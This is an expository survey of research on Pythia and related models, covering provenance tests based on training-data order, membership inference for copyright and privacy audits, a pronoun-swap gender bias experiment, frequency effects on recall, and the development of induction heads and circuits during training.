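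### Tracing a model by its data order

Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used Pythia's data order to test whether one model derives from another. A developer might suspect that a competitor's chatbot is a modified copy of its own model. Models tend to predict text seen recently in training better than text seen earlier, an effect Lesci and colleagues had measured in Pythia. The test relies on this pattern, which a copy should inherit.

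The developer draws a random sample of n sequences from its own training data and obtains the log-probability that the suspect model gives to each. It then ranks the sequences twice, by log-probability and by position in training, and calculates Spearman's rank correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a sequence's two ranks. ρ is 1 if the two rankings are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Some texts are much easier to predict than others, but this cannot bias the result, because the developer shuffled the data and easy texts are as likely to come early as late. The test uses no held-out texts, so there is no risk of choosing mismatched ones.

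To judge whether a correlation could be due to chance, the researchers convert it to a t-statistic:

t = ρ × √((n − 2) ÷ (1 − ρ²))

The p-value, calculated from t, is the probability that an unrelated model would produce a correlation at least this high. The correlations in the study were small, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, but t grows with the square root of the number of texts. With a correlation of 0.01, a sample of 1,000 sequences gives t = 0.3 and a p-value of 0.38, which is no evidence. With 100,000 sequences, t is 3.2 and the p-value is 0.0008. With a million, t is 10 and the p-value is below 10⁻²². Larger samples help because the random differences between texts increasingly cancel out, even though the signal in each text remains just as weak.

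Subtracting the log-probability that an unrelated reference model assigns to each text removes much of the variation in how hard texts are to predict, and cuts the number of queries needed about tenfold. Pythia models make good references for each other because the standard and deduplicated versions trained on similar text in different orders. With 100,000 sequences of 64 tokens, the p-value for the standard 12B model was about 10⁻¹⁸⁴ against its own data order and 0.95 against the deduplicated order. For the standard 1.4B model, the p-value against its own order was about 10⁻²³. When p-values are this small, an error in the data files is a far more likely explanation than coincidence.

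The test found such an error in the model that EleutherAI published as the deduplicated 2.8B. The model showed no relation to the order of the deduplicated data (p = 0.91) but a very strong one to the standard order (p ≈ 10⁻⁶⁰), so EleutherAI almost certainly trained it on the standard Pile. This would explain why Lesci and colleagues had doubts about the 2.8B checkpoints, and why Duan, Suri and colleagues found that this size, unlike the others, stayed near chance throughout training when tested on "recent" text. Any study that used the two 2.8B models to measure the effect of deduplication probably compared two models trained on the same corpus. The older version 0 of the deduplicated model does match the deduplicated order.

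Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested 29 models that other people had fine-tuned from Pythia. For 25 of them, the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower. The four exceptions were all 1.4B models, the smallest size tested. Three of these had a loss of 4.5 to 5.6 on text like Pythia's original training data, compared with about 3 for the models they came from. Heavy fine-tuning can therefore hide a model's origin, but in these three cases it also badly damaged the model's general ability to predict text.

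The method requires the ordered training data, which limits its use for outsiders. It also cannot show whether a particular text was in that data. If the developer has only text written by the suspect model, the test needs far more material. For the deduplicated 6.9B model, the median p-value was still 0.3 with 640,000 tokens of output and fell to 0.025 with 1.28 million. A variant that compares the original model with copies retrained on reshuffled data can work with a few hundred tokens, but the retraining is expensive.

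### Randomly inserted texts

Pooling can also help show whether a collection of documents was in the training data. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one document from each pair to insert. The institute's model, trained on the same data without the insertions, served as the control.

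The analysis focused on 4,832 pairs in which the inserted document was new to the model and appeared once. In 85% of these pairs, the inserted document gained more in log-probability than its partner. The average difference was 0.0221 per token, with a standard deviation of 0.0309, so the signal from a single pair is only 0.7 times the noise. Averaging over 13 pairs multiplies this ratio by √13, to about 2.6, which is enough to detect training on the collection four times out of five at the usual 5% significance level.

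When the researchers tested the same documents one at a time, the AUC was 0.767. At a threshold that flagged 1% of non-members, the test caught only 3.8% of members. Pooling 20 documents raised the AUC to 0.990. These results rely on a near-perfect reference model. With the public checkpoint from before the last stage of training, the researchers would have needed 87 pairs instead of 13. Without a reference model, no method had an AUC above 0.566 for single documents.

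Pooling removes random noise but not a consistent difference between the two groups. Most of the inserted text came from arXiv, and the model also became better at predicting arXiv papers it had never been trained on. Its predictions of those papers improved by 0.042 per token, more than the 0.023 improvement that came from inserting a paper. An auditor without comparison papers from the same field could therefore mistake training on similar papers for training on the papers being tested, and a larger collection would make this wrong conclusion look more certain.

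The Hubble models of Wei and colleagues show that a single text is easier to identify as training data when it occurs many times. The researchers chose at random which texts to leave out, so those texts are a fair comparison group. The table gives the highest AUC that any of four methods achieved on the model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | Book passages | Biographies | Exam questions |
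|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.545 | 0.571 | 0.580 |
| 4 | 0.620 | 0.686 | 0.731 |
| 16 | 0.813 | 0.897 | 0.943 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 256 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The number of copies a test needs also depends on corpus size. With the same number of copies, models trained on 100 billion tokens memorized the inserted texts better than models trained on 500 billion. Hubble also confirms that membership can be detectable with fewer copies than extraction requires. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the loss on it, but word-for-word recitation began to increase only at 16 copies.

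Most developers will not insert test passages for auditors. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) instead uses random strings that are already in the data, such as shortened web addresses and the hashes that identify versions of computer code. An auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format to serve as non-members. For each real string, the researchers generated 127 others, then used a combination of membership tests to rank the real one among them. If the model has not trained on the real strings, their ranks should be spread evenly.

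On single strings, the test reached an average AUC of about 0.6 at best with Pythia 12B. When the researchers pooled 100 strings, the p-value was 0.0031 or lower for every part of the training data they tested. For held-out data it was 0.28 or higher, so the test correctly found no evidence of training. The generated strings must match the real ones exactly in format, since even a difference in capital letters can cause false positives. If the same string occurs on several websites, a positive result shows that the model trained on the string but not which website's copy the developer used.

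### Copyright and privacy audits

A publisher with thousands of articles is much better placed than a person with one private letter to tell whether a model was trained on their text. The publisher can pool evidence across its articles, provided it has comparable ones that the developer could not have used, such as unpublished articles chosen at random. For a single letter, a positive result may mean little. Banaei and colleagues calculate that if 0.2% of the suspected documents were in the training data, and the threshold is set to flag 1% of those that were not, more than 99% of the documents their main test flags would be false alarms.

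In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on paraphrased documents, as a developer trying to avoid detection might, and then tested for the originals. The membership tests became much less accurate, although the models had still learned the content. The researchers conclude that such tests alone are not sufficient evidence of copying. They also note that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, on the use of books for training, relied on documents and the company's admissions, not on technical tests of the model.

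Paraphrasing creates a similar problem for privacy. Wei and colleagues trained Hubble models on reworded versions of the biographies, and the models could still supply personal details about the people in them. A test for the original wording could therefore find nothing even though the model reveals the private information.

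## How word frequencies in the data shape gender bias and factual recall

Most single texts have little effect on a model, but words and facts that recur across millions of texts can affect it much more. Suppose a corpus pairs "captain" with "he" far more often than with "she", and a model trained on it usually continues "The ferry captain said that" with "he". This correlation doesn't show why the model prefers "he". The model may have learned the preference from sentences about captains, or "he" may be the more common pronoun in the corpus. A researcher can test whether the pronouns matter by changing them, leaving the rest of the text as it was, training again and comparing the two models.

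Pythia's creators published two studies of word frequency in 2023. They altered pronouns in the training data to study gender bias, and they compared word counts in the data with the models' accuracy to study arithmetic and factual recall.

### The pronoun experiment

Biderman and colleagues used the deduplicated models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. They followed the same steps for each size:

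1. They loaded the checkpoint and optimizer state from 21 billion tokens before the end of training, near step 133,000.
2. They took the batches that the model had originally received after that point and replaced the masculine pronouns with feminine ones, so that "he" became "she". Feminine pronouns stayed as they were.
3. They trained the model on the altered batches, in the original order, to the end of the run.
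4. They compared the result with the original finished model.

The altered part made up the last 7% of training. In an additional, longer version for the 1.4B model, it began near step 113,000 and covered the last 21%, or 63 billion tokens.

The researchers measured gender bias with two benchmarks. One of them, WinoBias, consists of sentences about people in two occupations. In one sentence, a mover greets a librarian and asks where to find the books. The researchers added a question asking whether "him" or "her" could replace "the librarian", and recorded which pronoun the model found more probable. Here "her" counts as the stereotyped answer. The score is the share of stereotyped answers, so 1 means the model always follows the stereotype, 0.5 means it has no overall preference, and anything lower means it tends to go against the stereotype.

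CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they describe. For example, one pair about age matches "Old people can't learn new tricks" with the same sentence about young people. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, and 50% is meant to be neutral. Biderman and colleagues used only the pairs about gender.

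Retraining on the altered text lowered the WinoBias score at every model size. The 6.9B model favored stereotyped answers before the retraining and anti-stereotyped answers after it. The CrowS-Pairs score also fell at all four sizes, most clearly in the larger models, which had started higher. The effects appear only in graphs, without exact values. The retraining did little harm to general ability, with no major drop in accuracy on LAMBADA, which tests how well a model predicts a passage's last word.

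The researchers used larger models' greater capacity to explain opposite results on two benchmarks. They suggested that larger models are less stereotyped on WinoBias because they can learn more complex relations between occupations and pronouns, but more biased on CrowS-Pairs because they learn the patterns in their corpus more strongly. Whether bias grows with size therefore seems to depend on the benchmark.

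*Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* (2024) reports that the standard 1.4B and 2.8B models favour opposite genders on one of its sets of sentences, with gender-preference scores of −61 and +52. On two other sets, all the standard models favour the same gender.

### What the design isolates

The altered and original models had the same weights at the start of the altered segment, then trained on the same documents in the same order, with only the pronouns changed. The researchers also restored the optimizer state, so restarting training should have made little difference. The change in scores is therefore good evidence that altering the pronouns affected the models' behaviour.

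The pronoun-replacement experiment is weaker evidence about which feature of the pronouns mattered. The replacement made "she" more frequent both overall and near particular occupations. It also produced sentences in which a man's name is followed by "she", which are rare in ordinary English. Changing the pronouns only in sentences that mention an occupation, or only in sentences that don't, would help separate these effects.

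Each combination of size and length also had only one altered run, so it is hard to tell how much of a small difference is due to chance.

### How far the benchmarks can be trusted

In the original WinoBias, a system has to decide which of two people a pronoun refers to. In one of the test's two sentence types, grammar alone determines the answer, according to *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026). The Pythia version has no right answer, because nothing in the example indicates the librarian's gender. It measures only an association between occupation and pronoun. That is reasonable for a study of stereotypes, but the scores aren't comparable with those from the original test.

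The question format may also be too hard for the smallest models. A 70M model might choose "her" because the word is generally likely at that point, without taking the word "librarian" into account. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with a multiple-choice benchmark. Two models from the OLMo 2 family strongly preferred particular answer letters, which can make a biased model look neutral.

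CrowS-Pairs has a longer record of criticism. When Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020) introduced *CrowS-Pairs*, they had people check a sample of the pairs, and 80% passed, compared with 62% for StereoSet, a similar benchmark. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, then examined four benchmarks, including CrowS-Pairs and WinoBias, and found a range of flaws that threaten the benchmarks' ability to measure stereotyping. Biderman and colleagues knew of these criticisms and used the revised English pairs from *French CrowS-Pairs* (Névéol, Dupont and colleagues, 2022).

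Even the revised version measures gender bias imprecisely. It has 320 gender pairs, so a score near 58% has a 95% margin of error of more than 5 percentage points either way. The table shows some of the gender scores that Yahia and colleagues measured for the standard Pythia 1B model. The numbers of pairs are calculated from the percentages.

| Step | Stereotyped sentence preferred | Pairs out of 320 |
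|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 185 |
| 256 | 54.4% | 174 |
| 1,000 | 61.6% | 197 |
| 46,000 | 62.8% | 201 |
| 53,000 | 55.9% | 179 |
| 143,000 | 58.4% | 187 |

At step 0 the model has random weights and has learned no stereotypes, yet it prefers the stereotyped sentence in 185 pairs. The scoring method is a likely cause. Yahia and colleagues divide each sentence's log-probability by its length in bytes. An untrained model gives every token about the same probability, so the sentence with more bytes per token gets the better score. For example, "she" and "he" are one token each, but "she" has more bytes.

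After 300 billion tokens of training, the gender score was only two pairs higher than the untrained model's. Between steps 46,000 and 53,000, it fell by 22 pairs although nobody had altered the training text. Biderman and colleagues saw similar noise in their curves and left open whether it came from real changes in bias or from an unreliable benchmark. A small drop after the pronoun change could easily be part of this fluctuation, but their result is more convincing because the scores fell at all four model sizes and on both benchmarks.

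### Less bias or a different bias

The 6.9B model's score below 0.5 on WinoBias is an overcorrection. A model that links movers with "her" still infers gender from occupation, only in the other direction. Biderman and colleagues described the change as a success, and it does show that the intervention could reverse a preference. Removing the preference would probably have required replacing only some of the masculine pronouns, but they did not test different proportions.

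Some of the fall towards 0.5 may simply reflect a general shift to "her", since the altered text contained almost no masculine pronouns. If "him" is the stereotyped answer in half the items and "her" in the other half, a model that always answers "her" gets an overall score of exactly 0.5 and looks unbiased. Separate scores for occupations such as mover and librarian would help detect such a shift, because it would make the model less stereotyped about movers and more stereotyped about librarians.

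If the items are evenly divided between masculine-typed and feminine-typed occupations, a general shift toward "her" cannot explain a score below 0.5. To score that low, the model must choose "her" more often for the masculine-typed occupations than for the feminine-typed ones. This may be because the replacement changed more of the text about movers, which originally contained more masculine pronouns.

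LAMBADA would not reveal every harm either. Training on a biography that calls a male politician "she" throughout teaches the model something false about him, and the model could become worse at such facts while still predicting the last words of stories well. Testing which pronouns the model uses for well-known men would be a more direct check.

How to choose training data that produces a desired behaviour is an open problem, according to a 2026 position paper by Biderman, Khan and colleagues. They imagine an image generator that should show women in each profession at the rate found in US labour statistics, and ask what share of women the training data should contain. Matching the data to the target rate is not enough, and they know of no training method that reliably produces the desired result. A developer can learn from the pronoun experiment which way to change the data to reduce a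 stereotype, but not by how much.

### What a late change can reveal

The experiment shows that text from the last part of training can shift a bias the model already has, but it provides much less evidence about how the bias first formed. By step 133,000, the learning rate had fallen to about 11% of its peak, and the model had already learned English grammar and the common associations between words. In these respects, the intervention resembles fine-tuning more than early pretraining.

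Both versions of the experiment took place during the second pass through the deduplicated corpus, so the models had already trained once on the same documents with the original pronouns. Their behaviour changed anyway, which makes the result more striking. But the researchers tested the models immediately after training on the altered text, and models tend to predict recent text better than older text, so some of the effect might have faded if ordinary training had continued.

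The longer run on the 1.4B model does not resolve this because it both used three times as much altered text and started earlier, when the learning rate was still about 19% of its peak. To study how bias forms, researchers would need to alter the pronouns in the first few thousand steps and then continue with the original text. They could then test whether the early word frequencies still affected bias at the end of training or whether the more recent text had erased their effect.

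### Gender bias at successive checkpoints

Before Pythia, *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models* (Tang and Jiang, 2022) reported that gender bias in BERT and RoBERTa rose and fell during training. The study used checkpoints from other groups' replications of the two models.

EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* looked more closely at the start of training, in models with up to 410 million parameters. Between steps 100 and 1,000, the models began to learn gender agreement, for instance that "herself" can refer to a woman but not to a man. At about the same time, they suddenly began to strongly prefer male words. CrowS-Pairs gender scores also rose, though less sharply, and varied widely between random seeds.

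Word frequency alone may explain the sudden preference. Earlier research found that models learn how common each word is before they make much use of context. If male words are more common in the corpus, a model at that early stage would favour them after almost any prompt, whatever the occupation. Altering the pronouns in the data for the first 1,000 training steps would test this directly.

Yahia and colleagues tracked bias in the 1B model across 40 checkpoints and concluded that it appears early and then changes little. The overall CrowS-Pairs results fit this conclusion. The share of stereotyped choices rose from 43.6% at step 0 to 49.9% at step 2,000 and 55.9% at the end, so half of the increase came in the first 1.4% of training. The gender pairs had no such lasting rise, as the table shows.

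For some other groups, a higher score does not clearly indicate more bias. On pairs about sexual orientation, the score rose from 21.5% to 46.2%, which is closer to the supposedly neutral 50%. The rise could mean that the model learned stereotypes or that it stopped choosing sentences by their length.

**Bias and word pairs.** Yahia and colleagues also tested whether the model's preferences follow the corpus. They estimated how strongly two words are associated with pointwise mutual information:

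PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) ÷ (P(u) × P(v))]

P(u) and P(v) are the frequencies of the two words, and P(u, v) is how often they occur within 40 words of each other. If "captain" and "brave" occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their PMI is 2. For each benchmark item, the researchers subtracted the PMI of the less stereotyped wording from that of the stereotyped one. For Pythia, they took the counts from the first 10,000 training steps, about 21 billion tokens.

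In the untrained model, these differences had no positive correlation with the model's preferences. From step 2,000 onwards, the correlation was consistently positive on both CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet after the researchers controlled for word frequency and sentence length. This correlation is better evidence than the raw bias score that the model learned from the corpus, because an artefact of sentence length would not produce it. However, it does not establish the cause, because words that occur together also share topics and sources, and any of these could influence the model.

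Bias scores in OLMo 2 stayed fairly stable through later training, including the stages that turn a model into an assistant. Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining. The pronoun experiment suggests a narrower conclusion, because altering text in the last 7% of pretraining still changed the scores. An early bias is therefore not necessarily permanent, and may remain stable mainly because later text does nothing to counter it.

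The same study compared 25 models of about 1 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on a different mixture of data. Removing Reddit posts from one corpus brought the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks. This intervention covered the whole training run, but it changed topics and style as well as word frequencies. Mixing two corpora in different proportions gave StereoSet scores between 61.0% and 63.5%, with no steady trend. Each mixture was used for only one run, so differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

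Word counts explain less about gender bias in the training stages after pretraining. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked four successive versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 for stories about people in 15 occupations, using prompts that did not state gender. After the first stage of post-training, in which the model learns from example answers, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times those for the base model. They rose to 2.77 and then 3.14 times the base model's odds after the next two stages. If the base model had made half its characters women, the final version would have made about 76% of them women.

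The example answers contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, and they portrayed most of the 15 occupations as mainly male. The word counts would therefore predict a small shift at most, and the occupation counts would predict a shift toward male. Part of the first increase may come from the prompts, because the base model had to continue a first-person description while the later versions followed an instruction. This difference cannot explain the rise from 2.31 to 3.14, because all the later versions received the same kind of prompt.

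### Has bias research built on Pythia?

Biderman, Khan and colleagues write in their position paper that the gender bias literature has yet to build on Pythia and similar suites, which is too strong if taken literally. The study of text without gender-related language had already compared Pythia sizes in 2024, and *PolyPythias*, on which Biderman was the senior author, had tracked gender bias through training in 2025. Yahia and colleagues have since added the most detailed analysis of Pythia checkpoints and word pairs.

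The criticism is fairer if it refers to experiments on the training text. None of the three studies retrained a Pythia model on altered text. The 45 new runs in *PolyPythias* varied only the random seed, and the other two studies measured existing Pythia models. Three years after the pronoun experiment, these studies still haven't tried its most obvious extensions, such as changing the pronouns early in training or replacing only half of them. Limited compute is a poor excuse at the smaller sizes, since repeating the last 7% of the 410M run should take about 180 GPU-hours, based on the 2,540 the full run required.

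### Word counts and accuracy

In the second 2023 study, Biderman and colleagues tested the deduplicated models on arithmetic and general knowledge to find out whether models do better on tasks whose terms occur often in their training data, and when in training this relation appears.

In the arithmetic tests, models had to add or multiply two numbers, the first from 0 to 99 and the second from 1 to 50. Some prompts began with 4 or 16 solved examples, known as shots. For each first number, the researchers averaged a model's accuracy over all 50 second numbers and compared that average with how often the first number had appeared in the training text up to the checkpoint being tested.

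The Pythia researchers tested general knowledge with TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and included four solved examples in each prompt. For a question such as "Which river flows through Vienna?", they would count the training sequences that mention both Vienna and the Danube. An answer was correct only if it exactly matched an accepted one.

On both tasks, accuracy rose with frequency mainly in the larger models. Models with fewer than 1 billion parameters did badly even late in training and with 16 examples. Biderman and colleagues concluded that the correlation emerges with size. But when a model gets almost every question wrong, its accuracy can't differ much between common and rare terms, so the small models may have had a frequency effect that this test could not detect. The probability the models gave to the right answer would have been a more sensitive measure, just as log-probability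 can reveal memorization that the 32-token test misses.

The paper's introduction describes a "significant phase change" after step 65,000, when models with at least 2.8 billion parameters begin to show a correlation that earlier checkpoints lack. The paper's own multiplication results do not fit this description well. The table below shows the gap in accuracy, in percentage points, between problems whose first number is in the most frequent tenth and those whose first number is in the least frequent tenth, with four solved examples in the prompt.

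| Step | 160M | 1B | 2.8B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13,000 | 2.8 | 7.8 | 12.6 | 13.2 |
| 39,000 | 7.0 | 11.8 | 33.6 | 29.0 |
| 65,000 | 4.0 | 12.8 | 34.4 | 47.0 |
| 91,000 | 11.2 | 11.0 | 46.4 | 58.0 |
| 117,000 | 4.0 | 11.0 | 66.6 | 72.4 |
| 143,000 | 8.6 | 12.8 | 66.0 | 75.6 |

On multiplication, the gap widened over much of training. The 2.8B model's gap was already 33.6 points at step 39,000, about half its final 66.0, and its largest increase between consecutive measured checkpoints came before that step. The 12B model's largest increase came between steps 39,000 and 65,000. The best support for a late change comes from the 2.8B model with 16 examples, whose gap rose from 24.8 points at step 65,000 to 47.0 at step 91,000, but that gap had already been 30.6 at step 39,000. A sudden change on the other tasks remains possible, but the measured checkpoints are 26,000 steps apart, too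 far apart to date one precisely.

The measured effect of frequency also depends on the prompt. Without solved examples, the 2.8B model's gap never exceeded 10.8 points during training and ended at 4.0. With four solved examples, the fully trained model had a gap of 66.0 points.

The 2.8B results have a further complication, because the published "deduplicated" model of that size was almost certainly trained on the standard Pile, and the counts were not taken from that corpus. This probably has little effect on the result, because numbers that are common in one corpus should also be common in the other.

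A more basic problem is that numbers common in ordinary text, such as 1, 2 and 10, tend to be small or round and therefore easy to multiply by. The widening gap could mean that large models learn easy multiplication first. The counts also include page numbers, dates and prices, from which a model learns little about multiplication. An experiment could separate frequency from difficulty, for example by adding text that makes 83 as common as 10 and testing whether the model gets better at multiplying by 83.

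Biderman and colleagues suggest that developers could count how often a fact occurs in their data to predict whether a model of a given size can recall it. This could work even if frequency does not cause recall, but only if the relation between the two holds for other models and corpora. The multiplication results already show that the relation depends on how the researcher asks the question.

### When models learn facts

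Later research also casts doubt on the idea that frequency begins to affect recall only late in training. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared the estimated frequency of facts in several languages with a model's ability to recall them at six checkpoints. The model was more likely to recall frequent facts correctly, and this relation appeared early in pretraining and then strengthened. The pattern resembles the widening gap in Pythia's multiplication results more than a sudden change at step 65,000.

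Language models both learn and forget facts during training. *LMEnt* (2025) divides training into intervals of 20,000 steps and counts the facts a model gains and loses in each. It defines a fact's frequency as the number of passages in the interval that mention both the fact's subject and the answer. The model learned facts in the first interval and kept learning and forgetting them afterwards. It learned the highest share of facts in the last interval, when the learning rate was lowest.

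This seems to conflict with the evidence from Pythia that a text has its strongest immediate effect early in training, when the learning rate is high, but the two studies measure different things. A high learning rate may help a model fit the exact words of a passage, while a better-trained model may extract the fact in it more easily. This is consistent with experiments on repeated passages in Pythia, where later checkpoints memorized the passages more readily even at the same learning rate.

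The point at which a model learns a fact also depends on what counts as knowing it. *The Future of Facts* (2026) separates recall, where the model must produce the answer, from recognition, where it only has to identify the correct one. The two abilities appeared at different points in training, in the same order across model families and sizes. TriviaQA with exact matching tests only recall, so it cannot show when a Pythia model first learned something about an answer.

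The order in which a fact is stated can also matter. Earlier studies of fine-tuning found that a model trained on "A is B" does not necessarily learn "B is A". A count of sequences that mention both Vienna and the Danube does not distinguish between the two orders. It also includes sequences that contain both names but not the fact that the river flows through the city.

Invented facts avoid some of these problems. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses synthetic biographies in which the model can predict certain words only if it has learned the facts about that person. In the Hubble models, the invented biographies that appear frequently are also chosen at random, so they are no easier on average than the rare ones. The Pythia study of word counts lacked this control.

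## How internal mechanisms form during training

Word counts can suggest why a model prefers one answer to another, but not how its weights produce that answer. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out how by dividing the network into components with recognizable functions. Developmental interpretability also covers when and why each mechanism formed during training.

Researchers who look only at finished models can be misled. In a 2026 position paper, Biderman and colleagues describe how some researchers hoped to explain networks through neurons that respond to a single class of input, but later work found that these neurons damaged performance and were left over from early training. Biderman and colleagues also point out that most studies of circuits, the small sets of components that together carry out a task, examine one model at one checkpoint. With Pythia, researchers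 can look for the same circuit at 154 checkpoints and in models of many sizes.

### Induction heads and copying from context

An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Given the input "old ferry left . old", it raises the probability that "ferry" comes next, because "ferry" followed the earlier "old". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the preceding token. The position of "ferry" is therefore marked "preceded by old", and at the final "old" the induction head attends to the position with that mark and copies its token. Neither head is much use for copying without the other, so the ability might well develop quickly once both are partly in place.

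Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that induction heads form abruptly early in training, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, as models become better at using their context. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in Pythia in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. In most model sizes, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens, or about step 1,000.

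Armeni, Pranjić and Pollak (2024), in *Transformer verbatim in-context retrieval across time and scale*, measured the behaviour that such heads should support. In their prompts, a woman reads a list of three nouns, such as "patience, notion, movie", takes a coffee break and reads the list again. If the model can copy from context, its loss on the nouns should be much lower the second time:

repeat loss change = 1 − (loss at second reading ÷ loss at first reading)

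If "movie" has a loss of 12 bits when it first appears and 0.6 bits when repeated, its loss falls by 95%. The researchers averaged this reduction over 230 prompts for eight model sizes, from 14M to 12B, at 18 checkpoints.

Copying began to improve after about 1 billion tokens and levelled off after about 4 billion in the larger models. The 14M and 31M models needed about 20 billion. By the end of training, the change was close to 100% in every model larger than 31M and about 80% in the two smallest. When the second list contained different nouns, the change stayed below 10%, so the improvement came from copying and not just from more context.

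Smaller models needed more evidence that a list was repeating. In the finished 70M model, the change was 62% for the first noun and 95% for the last. During the transition, models of all sizes copied concrete nouns such as "whisky" better than abstract ones such as "respite", by 7 to 17 percentage points. Later, only the smallest models still copied concrete nouns slightly better. Armeni and colleagues suggest that concrete nouns occur in more predictable contexts, where repetition may be more likely.

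As the 12B model got better at copying, its scores on LAMBADA and three other benchmarks rose too, with rank correlations of about 0.95. This is weak evidence that copying supports the other abilities, because any two skills that improve early in training and then level off will correlate strongly.

The study measured only the models' output, so it can't show that induction heads did the copying. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the checkpoints are too far apart to establish whether the heads or the copying came first. Pythia has only three checkpoints between 1 and 5 billion tokens, at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000.

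### Circuits for four small tasks

Tigges and colleagues studied the models' internal mechanisms using four tasks that small models can learn and that earlier researchers had studied in other models.

| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation | Prompts | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to | "Mary", not "John" | 70 | Difference in logits |
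| Gendered pronoun | So Paul is such a good cook, isn't | "he", not "she" | 70 | Difference in logits |
| Greater-than | The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17 | A number above 32 | 200 | Difference in probability |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | "are", not "is" | 200 | Difference in probability |

A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers measured performance in models up to 12B, but for reasons of cost they searched for circuits only in sizes from 70M to 2.8B, at every checkpoint. The search had three steps:

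1. They paired each prompt with a corrupted version that calls for a different answer, such as one in which Mary gives John the drink.
2. They scored every connection between two components by estimating, from gradients, how much performance would suffer if that connection carried the signal from the corrupted prompt.
3. They kept the connections with the highest scores and looked for the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance while all the others carried the corrupted signal.

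The gradient estimates are less accurate than testing each connection separately, but separate tests would have been far too slow for so many checkpoints. A circuit found this way may also fail to reproduce up to a fifth of the model's performance.

Nearly all model sizes reached the same final performance on the tasks, at similar token counts. Beyond a certain size, larger models learned no faster. On the indirect-object task, the models from 410M to 2.8B learned fastest, while the 6.9B and 12B models learned at about the pace of the 160M model. Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn the skills that the training text calls for most often, so models trained on the same text learn them at similar times. The slow learning of the two largest models could be due to their lower learning rates or to the different starting weights that users have reported. The sizes may also agree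 less closely than they appear to, because the models were saved only at intervals. Two models that learned a task after 2.2 and 4.1 billion tokens would both first show it in the checkpoint from step 2,000.

In the fully trained 160M model, the circuit finds the indirect object in stages. Induction heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads pass this information on and steer attention away from the repeated name. Name-mover heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of "John". The larger models also use duplicate-token heads to detect the repetition. In models of all sizes, name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens into training, as the models improved at the task or just before.

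After the circuit had formed, individual attention heads changed function. In the 160M model, one head in layer 4 began acting as a name mover at about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion, near step 14,000. Late in training, the main successor head, which continues sequences such as "11, 12", lost that role while a head in layer 11 took it over. Performance on the tasks hardly changed. The researchers do not know how the model compensates.

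Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads by measuring how much of the effect at each stage passed through the expected kind of head. For example, if blocking all the earlier components that feed the name-mover heads lowered the logit difference by 2, and blocking only the S-inhibition heads lowered it by 1.2, the S-inhibition heads would account for 60% of the effect. The measured scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. In models from 160M to 2.8B parameters, the scores stayed stable after the circuit had formed.

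This is good evidence that the main steps persist while the heads that carry them out change, so a claim about one head may not hold at the next checkpoint. But the researchers tested persistence on only one of the four tasks, and a score of 50% means much else could have changed. They warn that harder tasks, which allow more solutions, could behave differently.

The set of components in each circuit changed less between checkpoints in larger models, although the gendered-pronoun circuit changed considerably even late in training. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the task. These correlations rest on at most six model sizes, so the lower ones could be due to chance.

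### Learning word statistics in rising order

Before models can copy names, they learn simpler patterns. A unigram model predicts each word from its overall frequency, a bigram model from the word before it, and a trigram model from the two words before it. In general, an n-gram model uses the previous n − 1 words.

The idea that networks learn simple statistics before complex ones came partly from work on images. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, showed that image classifiers rely first on means and covariances and only later on more complex patterns. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, proved that n-gram frequencies are the equivalent statistics for text, then tested Pythia models with 14M to 12B parameters.

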